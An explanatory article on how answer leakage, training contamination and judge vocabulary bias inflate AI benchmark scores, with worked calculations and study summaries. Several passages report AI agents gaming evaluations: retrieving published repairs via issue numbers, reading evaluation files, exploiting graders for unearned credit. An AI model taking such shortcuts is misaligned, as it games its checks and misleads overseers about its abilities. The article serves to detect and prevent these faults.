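# Leakage and judge circularity in AI benchmarks: how answers in the task materials and rewards for a framework's vocabulary distort scores

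## What are leakage and judge circularity, and how do they change a score?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's work on them. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to decide which of two methods works better. Regulators have begun to rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, notes that the EU AI Act includes benchmarks in its rules on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models with systemic risk.

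A benchmark's design can make its scores misleading. Answer leakage occurs when the model receives the answer, or enough of it to succeed, during the test by a route the benchmark's author did not intend. Training contamination occurs when the model was trained on the benchmark's items or close variants of them. Judge circularity occurs when a second language model, the judge, grades open-ended answers and its verdict depends on something it shares with the system or framework under test. Authors use different names for these faults, and all three can arise without any intent to deceive.

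### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and described each as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct number. The invented example below divides the task and the metric into smaller parts to show where leakage and circularity can occur.

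Suppose a software team has a code review method called "edge-first review". The reviewer lists the extreme inputs that a changed function can receive and traces each one through the new code before reporting any defects. The team builds a benchmark to test whether a language model can apply the method. In one item, an online shop gives a discount on orders of 100 euros or more. A programmer has rewritten the discount function to check for "more than 100", so a customer who spends exactly 100 euros now pays full price.

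| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | The instruction to the model | "Review this change with edge-first review" |
| Fixtures | Any text, file, data or message that the task puts before the model or in its working environment | The changed function, the shop's pricing rules, the code repository with its history |
| Answer key | The author's record of the right answer | An order of exactly 100 euros wrongly gets no discount |
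| Rubric | The written criteria for scoring an open-ended answer | One point each for listing the edge inputs, tracing them, finding the defect and proposing a correct repair |
| Judge | The language model that scores the answer, usually with the rubric | Reads the review beside the answer key and awards up to four points |
| Harness | The software that runs the model on the tasks, passes it the fixtures and collects its output | Opens a fresh copy of the repository for each attempt and forwards the review to the judge |

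Part of this scoring doesn't need a judge. If the model proposes a repair, the harness can run it against a unit test (a small program that checks one behaviour of the code) with an order of exactly 100 euros. Such a check is an execution oracle, which means it scores the output by running it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar mix of tests and judging, in which unit tests check whether an agent has closed a security hole in a login page and a language model grades the quality of the code against a rubric. But no unit test can establish that the model traced the edge inputs before it reported the defect, so the team needs a judge for the part of the score that concerns its method.

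### The three faults in one item

Answer leakage could come from the repository's history. If the last log entry is "discount must include orders of exactly 100", a model that opens the log can report the defect without listing any edge inputs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards institute, calls this solution contamination, meaning that the model gets access to information that improperly reveals the solution. Its examples include models that searched the internet for walkthroughs of hacking exercises.

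Training contamination would leave no trace in the fixtures. Suppose the team took the discount function from a public project, and the bug, the repair and a discussion of both had been on the web for years. A model trained on those pages may reproduce the repair even if the harness cuts off the internet and deletes the log. NIST distinguishes between published solutions that enter a model's training data and those that turn up in a search during the test. Because of both risks, it suggests that evaluation developers could share written solutions only on request. Bean and colleagues warn that memorised fragments of an answer, or closely related material, can also undermine a result, even if the model has not seen the exact item.

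Judge circularity can take the form of vocabulary bias, in which the judge gives credit for a framework's terms whether or not the answer does what the framework requires. Suppose a review opens with "Following edge-first review, I enumerated the edge inputs and traced each one" and continues with general remarks about variable names. A judge whose rubric gives points for edge inputs and tracing finds both terms and awards two points out of four. The effect can be large. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) found that a judge with highly consistent scores gave 10 of 20 points for substance to an output containing only a framework's labels. Circularity can also take the form of a preference for answers from the judge's own model family.

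NIST uses a related term, grader gaming, for when a model exploits a gap in automated scoring to get a high mark without doing the task as intended. The empty review above might be an example, or the model might equally have been just repeating the words of its prompt. The judge would score the review too high in either case.

### Construct validity

Each of these faults damages construct validity, which is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability named in the benchmark's title. Skill at edge-first review is a construct, meaning that the team can't measure it directly, as they could a person's height, and has to infer it from the points. Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea of construct validity for psychological testing in 1955. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two usual checks with a pair of mathematics benchmarks,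 MATH and FrontierMath. Their scores should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and each should correlate less with a geography or history quiz than with the other (discriminant validity). If all benchmarks correlate equally well with one another, we have little reason to say that MATH measures mathematical ability rather than some general skill at benchmarks.

A benchmark can produce consistent scores without measuring the ability it is meant to measure. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with a split-half reliability of 0.95, which means that two halves of the test rank models almost identically. Its items come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones trained on that site, so the scores are stable but reflect memory. The book adopts a causal account of validity, under which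 differences in the ability must produce the differences in the scores. Contamination lets something other than the ability affect the scores, as does a leaked log entry or a judge that rewards certain words. Adding items averages out random error but not these influences, because they are systematic. Running the edge-first benchmark ten times would make the team's estimate more precise but would not remove the distortion.

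### The arithmetic of leakage

A short calculation shows how much a leak can move a score. Let *c* be the model's true solve rate, the share of items it would solve if nothing leaked. Let *l* be the share of items that leak, and assume that the model always solves those. On the clean items, a share of 1 − *l*, it still succeeds at rate *c*. Hence:

observed rate = *c*(1 − *l*) + *l*

If a model can solve 40% of the items without leaked answers (*c* = 0.40) and 25% of the items are leaked (*l* = 0.25), the clean items contribute 0.30 to the score and the leaked items contribute 0.25. The observed rate is 0.55, which is 15 percentage points above the model's actual ability.

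The same expression equals *c* + *l*(1 − *c*), where *l*(1 − *c*) is the inflation. A leak can only help on items the model would otherwise have failed, so weak models gain most. When a quarter of the items leak, a model with a true rate of 0.10 gains 22.5 points and one with a true rate of 0.90 gains 2.5. Their scores would move closer together on a leaderboard, but their order would stay the same.

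The formula assumes that the leaked items are, on average, as hard for the model as the rest, which may not be true of real leaks. If the model could have solved every item in the leaked quarter anyway, the observed rate would stay at 0.40, and if it would have failed all of them without the leak, the rate would be 0.65. An author who writes long explanatory notes for the hardest items and leaves them in the fixtures pushes the rate toward 0.65.

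The assumption that the model always solves a leaked item is also a simplification, since a model can overlook a log entry or misremember a page. Truong and Koyejo's simulation of contamination assumes that models answer memorised items correctly 95% of the time. Using that value lowers the observed rate in the example from 0.55 to about 0.54, a small correction compared with the one for difficulty.

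An author who knows *l* can calculate the true rate as *c* = (observed rate − *l*)/(1 − *l*), but usually nobody knows *l*. An observed rate of 0.55 could then equally come from a benchmark with no leakage and a model with a true rate of 0.55, or from a benchmark in which 55% of the items leak and a model that can solve none of them without the leaked answers.

### Leaks in a comparison

Researchers often care less about the rate than about the difference between two arms, the conditions that an experiment compares. The team in the example might give one arm a description of edge-first review (the treatment) and the other a plain request to review the code (the control). Suppose the method works, and the true rates are 0.60 for the treatment and 0.40 for the control. The effect of a leak in a quarter of the items then depends on which arm it reaches.

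| Where the leak occurs | Treatment | Control | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.60 | 0.40 | 20 points |
| Both arms | 0.70 | 0.55 | 15 points |
| Control only | 0.60 | 0.55 | 5 points |
| Treatment only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 30 points |

A leak in both arms multiplies the gap by 1 − *l*, so the gap shrinks but keeps its direction. The log entry would have this effect because both arms work in the same repository.

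A leak can affect only one arm when the arms receive different materials. The description of the method might include a worked example that uses the discount function, which would help only the treatment. Or the team might pad the control's prompt to the same length with general advice, and mention in passing that discounts should start at exactly 100 euros. A leak in the control cancels the 20-point effect once it covers a third of the items, and beyond that the useless prompt appears to beat the useful one. Something similar happened in *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo, 2026), which tests error messages that help AI agents repair a rejected request. Leaked answers in an early version let the control roughly tie with the treatment. Leakage can therefore hide an effect as well as create one, and an author who looks for leaks only after a suspiciously good result will miss those that hide an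 effect.

Narrowed gaps are also harder to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two independent proportions, the team would need about 1.7 times as many items per arm to detect the 15-point gap as the 20-point gap with equal confidence, and about 16 times as many for the 5-point gap. A small pilot with a leaky control would very likely show no effect. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed, so few authors would have an estimate of how uncertain that result was.

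Vocabulary bias acts like a leak that affects only the treatment arm. Only the treatment's prompt contains the method's terms, so answers from that arm repeat them far more often. If the terms alone earn a quarter of the rubric points, *l* is again 0.25. If the two arms' reviews are equally good and would otherwise both score 0.40, the treatment scores 0.55 and the other arm 0.40. The method then appears to add 15 points even though it did not improve the reviews.

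### Why author-built benchmarks are exposed

In the example, one team wrote the method, the tasks, the answer key and the rubric, which is natural because nobody else knows the method well enough to say what correct use looks like. As a result, the phrase "edge inputs" appears in the treatment arm's prompt, the answer key and the rubric. A model in the control arm might find the same defect, call it "an off-by-one error at the discount threshold", and lose points because its wording doesn't match.

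Leakage through the prompt is also more likely when the same author writes the task descriptions and the program that checks the answers. Anthropic advises making everything the grader checks clear from the task description, so that agents don't fail because of an ambiguous specification. The advice is sound, but an author who follows it carelessly will describe the right answer while explaining what counts as success. Canedo thinks any benchmark with this shared authorship is at risk, because the descriptions and the program both express one person's idea of what is correct.

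The choice of test items can also distort a score. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, argue that designers may pick examples that favor a particular approach, intentionally or not. In their example, two models each solve half of all tasks in a field. If the test set contains only tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A looks far better although the two are equally able. A team that collects items while trying out its own method can drift toward such a set by keeping the cases where the method proved instructive.

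Many benchmarks have at least some of these features. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, from papers published between 2018 and 2024, 43.3% used new items that their authors wrote by hand and 31.2% used items generated with a language model. A judge did at least part of the scoring in 17.1%. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Reusing older items has its own risk because they are more likely to be in the training data, which is one reason Bean and colleagues recommend new datasets. Writing new items lowers the risk of training contamination but increases the other two risks.

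Canedo's second experiment shows how hard the resulting scores are to interpret. It used an invented billing service, and the treatment succeeded in all 30 attempts with each of three models. Canedo tells readers to be wary of that perfect result because the same researchers wrote the service's rules and created the method. Canedo puts more trust in the earlier experiment, in which one of the three models showed no significant gain over plain-English error messages.

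## How does the answer end up in the task materials or within the model's reach?

An answer can leak through the text that the harness passes to the model, such as the task description, an error message or a bug report. It can also be in a file in the working environment or on a web page that the model can fetch. Authors can search the prompts for the answer before a run. They also need to check the agent's permissions to see what it could fetch, and read the logs to see what it fetched.

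### Success criteria and error messages

Canedo's recipe experiment shows how both the prompt and the error messages can reveal the answer. An agent sends a recipe to an online service and asks for a conversion, such as to French cuisine or a different number of servings. A program called a validator checks each request and rejects recipes that break the service's rules. One rule forbids coconut milk in French dishes, and another accepts only certain brands of gluten-free flour for people with coeliac disease. After a rejection, the agent can correct the recipe and try again, up to five times.

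The experiment has three arms, which share the validator and the ten tasks and differ only in the reply to a rejected request:

- In the generic arm, the agent learns only that validation failed.
- In the plain-English arm, the agent reads a diagnosis of each fault, for example that coconut milk isn't traditional in French cuisine.
- In the structured arm, the agent reads the same diagnosis and also receives a machine-readable list of repairs, with the exact ingredient, brand or amount to use.

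The plain-English arm is the important control because it should show whether the structured list adds anything to a clear error message. Canedo traced this control's early tie with the structured arm to two leaks.

One leak was in the plain-English messages, which contained the repairs as well as the diagnoses. They named the accepted brands, the replacement ingredients and the precomputed amounts, so both arms received the answer in different forms. Canedo rewrote the messages to leave only the diagnosis, but the gap between the arms widened less than expected. The other leak was in the prompt, because the harness copied each task file's description and success criteria into it word for word. The success criteria were notes for the experimenter, and one of them was "Agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream". This gave all three arms the answer, which helped the two weaker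 arms, generic and plain English, most.

Canedo describes the early result only as a rough tie, so we can't calculate by how many points the leaks changed the scores. The leaks may also have influenced the choice of tasks. A still earlier trial on simple recipes found almost no difference between the generic and structured arms, so the researchers concentrated on rules that a model can't guess. They don't include that trial in their reported results because its error messages may also have contained the answers.

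To prevent a repeat, the researchers wrote a script that searches the prompts for known answers. It works in four steps:

1. The script collects the repair values from the validator's own tables of forbidden combinations and accepted brands.
2. It adds a handwritten list of paraphrases that a capable model would recognise, such as the scaling ratio 1.625 or the worked example "11 eggs".
3. It searches every task field that the model sees for all of these strings.
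4. If it finds a match, it exits with an error, which makes the automated build fail before the evaluation starts.

After the researchers had fixed both leaks, they ran each of the ten tasks three times per arm with each of three models.

| Model | Generic | Plain English | Structured | Structured minus plain English | p (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% | 36.7 points | 0.0011 |
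| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% | 40.0 points | 0.0022 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 13.3 points | 0.435 |

The rough tie had become a large gap for both Claude models, but fixing the messages had also changed what the experiment measures. In the early version, both arms received the repairs, one in prose and the other in structured form. In the final version, only the structured arm receives them. The gap therefore includes the value of being given the answer as well as any value of the format. Separating the two would take another arm, such as one with a plain-English message that names the right flour. Canedo calls the comparison a clean test of structure because both arms get the same diagnosis, but they still differ in what the agent knows, so the result doesn't justify the paper's claim that structure beats verbosity. The early tie suggests that the format matters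 little, but it is weak evidence because the success criteria had leaked.

Before searching for leaks, an author therefore has to decide what information each arm should have. The brand name is a leak in the recipe experiment only because the plain-English arm isn't supposed to have it.

### Ten tasks, three runs each

The p-values in the table come from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split the successes between two arms at least this unevenly. The test assumes all attempts are independent, but each group of 30 consists of ten tasks run three times, and runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. On a recipe with three faults, both Claude models failed all three runs in the plain-English arm and passed all three in the structured arm. These twelve attempts contain little more information than four would.

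A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task. With *m* = 3, 30 attempts count as 15 independent ones if *ρ* = 0.5 and as 10 if *ρ* = 1. In the latter, extreme case, the result for Claude Haiku would be equivalent to about 10 of 10 tasks against 6 of 10, and Fisher's test would give p = 0.09 instead of 0.001.

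This correction alone is too conservative, because both arms attempt the same tasks. Comparing the arms within each task removes the differences in difficulty between tasks, which Fisher's test does not account for. Canedo gives the counts for nearly all tasks, pooled over the three models, so each arm has nine attempts per task.

| Task | Plain English (of 9) | Structured (of 9) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
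| Certified gluten-free flour | 1 | 9 | +8 |
| Three faults at once | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Certified flour, then certified oats | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| French recipe with coconut milk | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Italian recipe with vegan cheese | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Second cuisine or technique rule | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| Meringue with baking powder | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Scaling by 1.625 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Scaling by 1.583 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Scaling by 1.375 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
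| Total (of 90) | 47 | 74 | +27 |

The counts for the second cuisine or technique rule follow by subtraction from the totals. The paper gives the plain-English result for the Italian recipe as 0 of 9 in one place and 3 of 9 in another. The 0 fits better with its other figures.

If the structured list had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Eight tasks show a difference, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of signs. Of these, 8 give a total at least as far from zero as 27, so p = 8/256, or about 0.03. With the other figure for the Italian recipe, p rises to just under 0.05. Treating all 180 attempts as independent would give a p-value below 0.0001. The average gain is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 55 based on the ten differences.

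The gain on tasks of this kind is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. More runs of the same ten recipes would hardly reduce that uncertainty, because most of the variation is between tasks. The pooled counts also can't confirm the result for each model separately, although the published p-values are presented as doing so.

### What a string search misses

Searching for known answers can miss a leak, as the last four tasks in the table show. The plain-English arm succeeded in 30 of 36 attempts at these tasks and the structured arm in 29, although the messages contained no literal repair. A message that a meringue should not contain a chemical leavener like baking powder is equivalent to an instruction to remove it. For the scaling tasks, the message gave the amount that the agent had sent and the required ratio, so the agent only had to multiply. The whole gap between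 the arms comes from the other six tasks, where the plain-English arm succeeded in 17 of 54 attempts and the structured arm in 45.

Canedo accepts that any honest error message contains such hints, but points out that their wording was a choice. A bare error code would have widened the gap, and a request for a traditional French dairy substitute would have narrowed it. Authors can't use a script to decide how much a fair control should reveal, so the best they can do is publish the exact messages, as the researchers did, and let readers judge.

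A search can also flag text that doesn't give the answer away. In the edge-first example, a script that looks for "exactly 100" and its paraphrases would find the revealing log entry, but it would also match the shop's pricing rules, which grant the discount on orders of "100 euros or more". The model needs these rules to tell that the new code is wrong. Someone has to check whether each match states the answer or only makes it possible to work it out. The scanner for AppSci-Bench, another benchmark, also raised false alarms.

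### Scoring rules that only one arm knows

The prompt can distort a comparison even if it contains no answers. *MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) describes an agent that searches research papers for a material's magnetic order, the pattern in which the magnetic moments of its atoms are arranged. The paper compares three arms that use the same language model: one answers from memory, one reads the abstracts from a single search, and one works as a full agent that searches repeatedly and reads papers. The arms may differ only in the evidence the model receives and what it learns about that evidence, so the remaining instructions, the required answer fields and the scoring must be identical.

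Sun and Peng broke this rule twice during development. In one case, they required the full agent, but not the two simpler arms, to state the temperature at which an order applies. The scorer skipped its temperature check when the field was empty, so the simpler arms could leave it blank without penalty, while the agent could lose credit for a wrong entry. In the other case, only the full agent received the definition of a matching answer and the criteria for assigning confidence scores. This favored the agent, because the comparison then partly measured which arm knew the scoring rules.

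Both mistakes changed a conclusion without producing an error message. Sun and Peng now build every prompt from a single file, and an automated test checks that the shared parts are identical character for character. The one exception is an instruction to avoid retracted papers and disreputable journals, which only the full agent receives because only it has tools to check them. Any arm that cites such a paper still loses its citation credit for that order, so the simpler arms could be at a slight disadvantage. The effect is probably small, because citations make up 15% of the total score.

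A similar test would suit the edge-first benchmark. If the treatment's prompt includes the judge's rule of awarding a point for tracing inputs, the control's prompt has to include it too.

### Bug reports and their metadata

Many coding benchmarks take their task descriptions from bug reports by outsiders, so the benchmark's creators don't control what the descriptions reveal. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such tasks from Python projects on GitHub. The model reads a bug report, called an issue, and has to fix the bug. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* by Liang and colleagues found that models could name the file that needed fixing more often on this benchmark than on tasks from outside it, which might mean that they remember the fixes.

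Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, tested this explanation by pairing 199 of the benchmark's issues with control issues that came from the same projects but are not in SWE-bench. Each pair had similar lengths, merge dates and numbers of changed files. Before asking any model to name the file, they checked whether the issue already did so. A file path or file name from the accepted repair appeared word for word in 63 of the 199 benchmark issues (31.7%) and in 57 of the controls (28.6%).

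The similar rates suggest that file names are common in bug reports generally, not just in SWE-bench. Users often paste an error trace that lists the files involved. A developer who repairs the bug has the same information, so a file name in the report doesn't make the repair task unfair. But it does spoil a test of memory, because a model can copy the name from the report instead of recalling it.

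Yang and colleagues excluded 98 pairs, almost half, because at least one issue in each pair named a file. They excluded one more because both of its issues concerned the same bug, which left 100 pairs. On these, GPT-4.1 included a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark issues and 61% of the controls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −3 to +23 points, so the result neither confirms nor rules out an advantage on the benchmark.

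The exclusions also changed the sample. The remaining benchmark issues averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for those removed, and the share of excluded pairs ranged from 26.7% for the Sphinx project to 76.0% for scikit-learn. A result from the remaining pairs applies to short reports without file names. Applying the same rule to both members of a pair keeps the comparison fair but can't restore the kinds of issue that were lost.

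Even so, the counts are a lower bound because the search found only literal matches. It would miss an issue that describes the faulty component in other words. Yang and colleagues also searched for a more direct leak, where an issue contains a substantial line of code from the accepted repair. In 18 pairs, at least one issue contained such a line.

Metadata such as an issue number or a link can lead an agent with web access to the answer, even if the metadata contains no part of it. Yang and colleagues therefore removed issue numbers, links and similar identifiers from the prompts of both groups. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) tested agents that repair security flaws and saw several search for the issue number and retrieve the published repair verbatim.

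### Rubric criteria that restate the question

Open-ended tasks may have no single answer to leak, but the wording of the question can still reveal what the judge will reward. If the task is to write a research plan that "handles missing data and compares three baselines", and the rubric gives a point for each, a model can earn both points by repeating the request.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this criterion leakage in *PaperGym*. They built 20,000 research-planning tasks from published papers and tried to prevent leakage by taking the question from each paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. A language model then writes criteria for each task, and the researchers keep the ten it ranks as most important when judged against the reference answer.

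Wang and colleagues measured the leakage by giving a language model each question with its criteria and asking whether each criterion could be inferred directly from the question alone. The leakage rate is the share of criteria that the model judged inferable. It was 3.7% for the new training set and slightly under 5% for each of two accompanying test sets. The same check gave 11.9% for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 17.4% for RubricHub Science and 19.2% for ResearchQA. Two versions of ResearchPlanGen, an older set of research-planning tasks, had the highest rates, at 31.3% and 34.1%.

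A rate of 34% means that a model might earn about a third of the points by paraphrasing the question, if all criteria carry equal weight and the judge accepts a paraphrase. A judge that requires a specific and workable proposal might not accept one.

The comparison between datasets also has weaknesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote PaperGym's criteria and also decided which criteria leaked. If it tends to classify its own phrasing as original, PaperGym's measured leakage rate is too low. The model also drafts some of the candidate criteria from the question alone, so one would expect many of them to be inferable from the question. Either the ranking removes nearly all of these or the leakage check misses some. A second model's verdicts and a small sample labelled by people would help to settle this.

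The check is also limited because the model sees the criterion before judging whether the question implies it. A requirement can look obvious in hindsight even if no model would have included it unprompted. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring answers that a model gives without the information it should need, as in the no-context runs used for some benchmarks.

### Files in the working environment

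An agent that repairs software needs a copy of the project, and this copy can contain the repair. Le and colleagues describe two common ways this happens. The project's version history may include later commits (saved changes to the code), one of which may be the developers' own repair. How much history the agent can see depends on how the benchmark's author obtained the code, since a copy of the full repository contains more history than a plain archive. The harness may also put files about the task, such as a description of the correct repair, beside the source code and let the agent read them.

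Their own dataset of 112 security-related bugs in 84 projects keeps the ground truth out of the agent's container, the isolated environment in which the agent works. Each case includes the developers' repair, but only a separate validation program uses it. Before admitting a case, the researchers apply this repair and confirm that the project builds, no longer crashes on the known input and passes all tests. The agent receives the bug report and the faulty code but never sees the repair, and the harness adds the developers' new tests only after the agent has finished.

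This separation can also lower scores unfairly. Le and colleagues found that some agents write their own tests in the same files that the harness later changes. The harness then can't add the developers' tests and records a failure, even if the repair is correct. Tight permissions can have a similar effect, for example by preventing the agent from installing software it needs to build the project. An author who locks down the container should therefore check that a known good repair still passes under the same conditions.

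Helpful information in the environment can change the score even when it doesn't leak the answer. In the same experiments, instructions for building and testing the project raised the share of repairs that stopped the known crash by about 20% for programs in C and C++. The effect was much smaller for Go and Rust, where these steps are more uniform and an agent can work them out from the files. Two benchmarks with the same bugs could therefore report quite different success rates if only one explains the build. Le and colleagues conclude that a success rate means little unless readers know what information the harness provided.

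The harness itself can leak reference answers or hidden test information. Yang and colleagues looked for this information in the prompts, examples and other parts of the harness in nine configurations of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on benchmarks for coding, science, web navigation and customer service. They confirmed leaks in four configurations, three in the current version (AssistantBench, SciCode and TAU-bench Airline) and one in an older version (USACO).

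For several others, the available records could neither confirm nor rule out an incident. Before discussing the nine cases, the two researchers who independently coded the evidence agreed on the incident judgement in only four. Even a careful outside audit can therefore fail to establish whether an incident occurred, especially if nobody kept the logs.

### Answers on the web

An agent with a browser can find solutions online that aren't in any fixture. NIST classes this as solution contamination even if the agent breaks no rule. If the instructions permit web searches, an agent can find the answer key while following them, but its score no longer shows that it can solve the problem.

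Agents often have the opportunity to run such searches. Yang and colleagues consider this route open if the agent can retrieve information, the prompt contains something to search for and there is evidence that nothing blocks access. They found it fully open in seven of the nine leaderboard configurations and partly open in the other two. They also tried 40 searches for 20 SWE-bench tasks, and in 35 of them the first ten results included a page linked to the task. The correct repair was directly reachable for 7 searches, partly reachable for 23 and out of reach for 10.

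These figures show what an agent could find with one search service on one day, but they don't establish that any agent did. The project's repair record lists 29 visits to copies of GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, but the agent that made them was not the one under audit. Yang and colleagues therefore left the audited configuration's status as unknown.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, tested search agents on three benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found copies of the benchmark with correct answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, this would change the overall score by less than half a point, which could reverse the order of two models with nearly equal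 scores but would hardly matter when the scores are far apart.

The drop probably understates how much the copies raised scores, because blocking one site leaves others that may hold the same answers. Cutting off the web would prevent this, but a web research benchmark requires web access. Its developers can block known copies, log every page the agent opens, and exclude or rerun any item where one of those pages contained the answer.

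### From an exposed answer to a false score

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, group these routes with scoring faults under the term exposure, meaning any unintended access to information or control that can raise the score. They identify five sources of exposure along the path from the task to the score. Their cases include agents that recover public solutions, read evaluation files, work out the pattern by which a program generates the tasks, exploit feedback or benefit from invalid scoring. An agent can gain a false score without intending to, for example when a faulty grader gives credit for an empty file.

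Exposure doesn't necessarily change a result. Shao and colleagues call a score misleading only when there is evidence of three steps: the benchmark made the shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the outcome. The score stands if an agent opens a hidden file but its content doesn't influence the submission, or if the agent copies exposed labels but gets no points for them.

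To measure the damage, they subtract the score without the shortcut from the score with it, on the same task:

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended)

The second score can come from a rerun with the shortcut removed or from another defensible baseline. Without either, an auditor can say that the agent used the shortcut but not how many points it added.

Shao and colleagues applied this method to 2,385 records of agent runs from 15 benchmarks. They found both exposures and evidence that agents had exploited them in 67.0% of the runs on Frontier Science and 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab. In the cases with a comparison score, *G* was between 0.45 and 1.00. Since no score exceeds 1, the agents would have scored at most 0.55 on those tasks without the shortcut.

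These values are not typical of agent benchmarks. The two high percentages each come from a single benchmark, and *G* is available only for cases where the researchers had something to compare. A language model made the attributions, but it had to cite specific events and files, and a further check compared those citations with the original records.

One of the AutoLab cases is hard to assign to a single route. The agent had to construct a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The best known solution, which uses 60 comparisons, is public. The agent submitted this solution and received full marks, but its record shows no independent search, and Shao and colleagues count the score as misleading. The agent may have learned the solution in training, in which case blocking the web or cleaning the container would not have prevented the result.

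## Can the items be answered without the skill they are meant to test?

A script like Canedo's can only find answers that appear in the text, but a model may also be able to guess answers from a pattern across items. Suppose every change in the edge-first benchmark contains exactly one defect, and the defect always concerns a threshold. A model could write "the new code treats the boundary value wrongly" for every item without reading any code, and it would usually be right. The script would miss this because no fixture contains that sentence.

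An author can test for such patterns by running the model on the items without information that the skill requires, which is called a partial-input baseline. If the items work as intended, the score should fall to chance, which is 25% for questions with four options, 50% for questions with two, and close to zero for most open questions.

The method became well known in 2018 through research on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. trained classifiers on only the second sentence, called the hypothesis. These classifiers often predicted the right label, even though the label depends on how the two sentences relate.

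### What to withhold

| Baseline | What the model receives or does | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No context | The question, without the documents that should supply the answer | The model already knows the answer or can guess it |
| Question only | The question, without options, source text or files | The wording points to the answer |
| Options only | The answer options, without the question | The right option looks different from the wrong ones |
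| No image | The text of a question about a picture | The picture is unnecessary |
| Do-nothing agent | The whole task, but the agent takes no action | The scorer accepts an empty reply or the starting state |

Multiple-choice options can give away the answer because question writers often add the wrong ones artificially, which can make the right one stand out. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a blog post by shash42, describes training a simple classifier on numerical representations of the options alone. The classifier's accuracy gives a lower bound on how much the options reveal. The post also reports that at least half of MMMU Pro, a set of questions about images, can be answered without the images. Memorised items could produce such a result, but shash42 stresses that shortcuts of this kind don't depend on memory.

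Training a classifier is a stricter test than prompting a language model, which may miss a pattern it hasn't been trained or prompted to find. Once developers start optimising for the benchmark, shash42 expects them to find even shortcuts that current models don't use, which some authors would call harmless. Scores would then rise without any gain in the skill.

Scores from guessing also vary. On 100 questions with four options, they fall between about 17% and 33% in 95% of runs, so a small pilot can detect only giveaways that raise scores substantially.

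### Retrieval questions without the documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model. Benchmarks for these systems contain questions that should require the documents to answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, gave three models the questions from three such benchmarks without any documents. They then rebuilt the questions with a procedure called SeedRG and repeated the test. The table gives the accuracy without documents on the original and the rebuilt questions.

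| Dataset | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0% → 1.4% | 45.9% → 13.5% | 31.1% → 4.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 62.9% → 11.4% | 38.6% → 12.9% | 40.0% → 5.7% |
| QASC | 75.0% → 14.0% | 82.0% → 17.0% | 77.0% → 16.0% |

The paper's text gives the range for the original questions as 31–78%, but its results reach 82%. QASC questions have eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%, and scores on the rebuilt versions come close to that.

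SeedRG works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the names in a question and its documents, along with the chain of facts that connects them.
2. It replaces each name with an unfamiliar one of the same type throughout the question, answer and documents. A question about the singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band becomes one about the singer of Mellow Vibes Harmony.
3. The procedure checks that the chain of facts still has the same structure.
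4. A model tries the question three times without documents. If any reply contains the answer, the procedure rejects the item and tries other names.

Simply asking a model for new questions worked less well. Liu and colleagues instructed it to use different facts and to make the documents necessary, but the three test models still answered 18–53% of the resulting questions without the documents. One question was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, which a model can easily answer from its training.

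To measure how much the documents matter, Liu and colleagues compare accuracy with the gold documents, the ones known to contain the necessary facts, and accuracy with none:

answerability = accuracy(gold documents) − accuracy(no documents)

On the original QASC questions, GPT-5 scored 0.930 with the gold documents and 0.750 without them. The difference, called answerability, was 0.180, so even perfect retrieval could have added only 18 percentage points. On the rebuilt questions, GPT-5 scored 0.850 with the documents and 0.140 without them, which raised answerability to 0.710.

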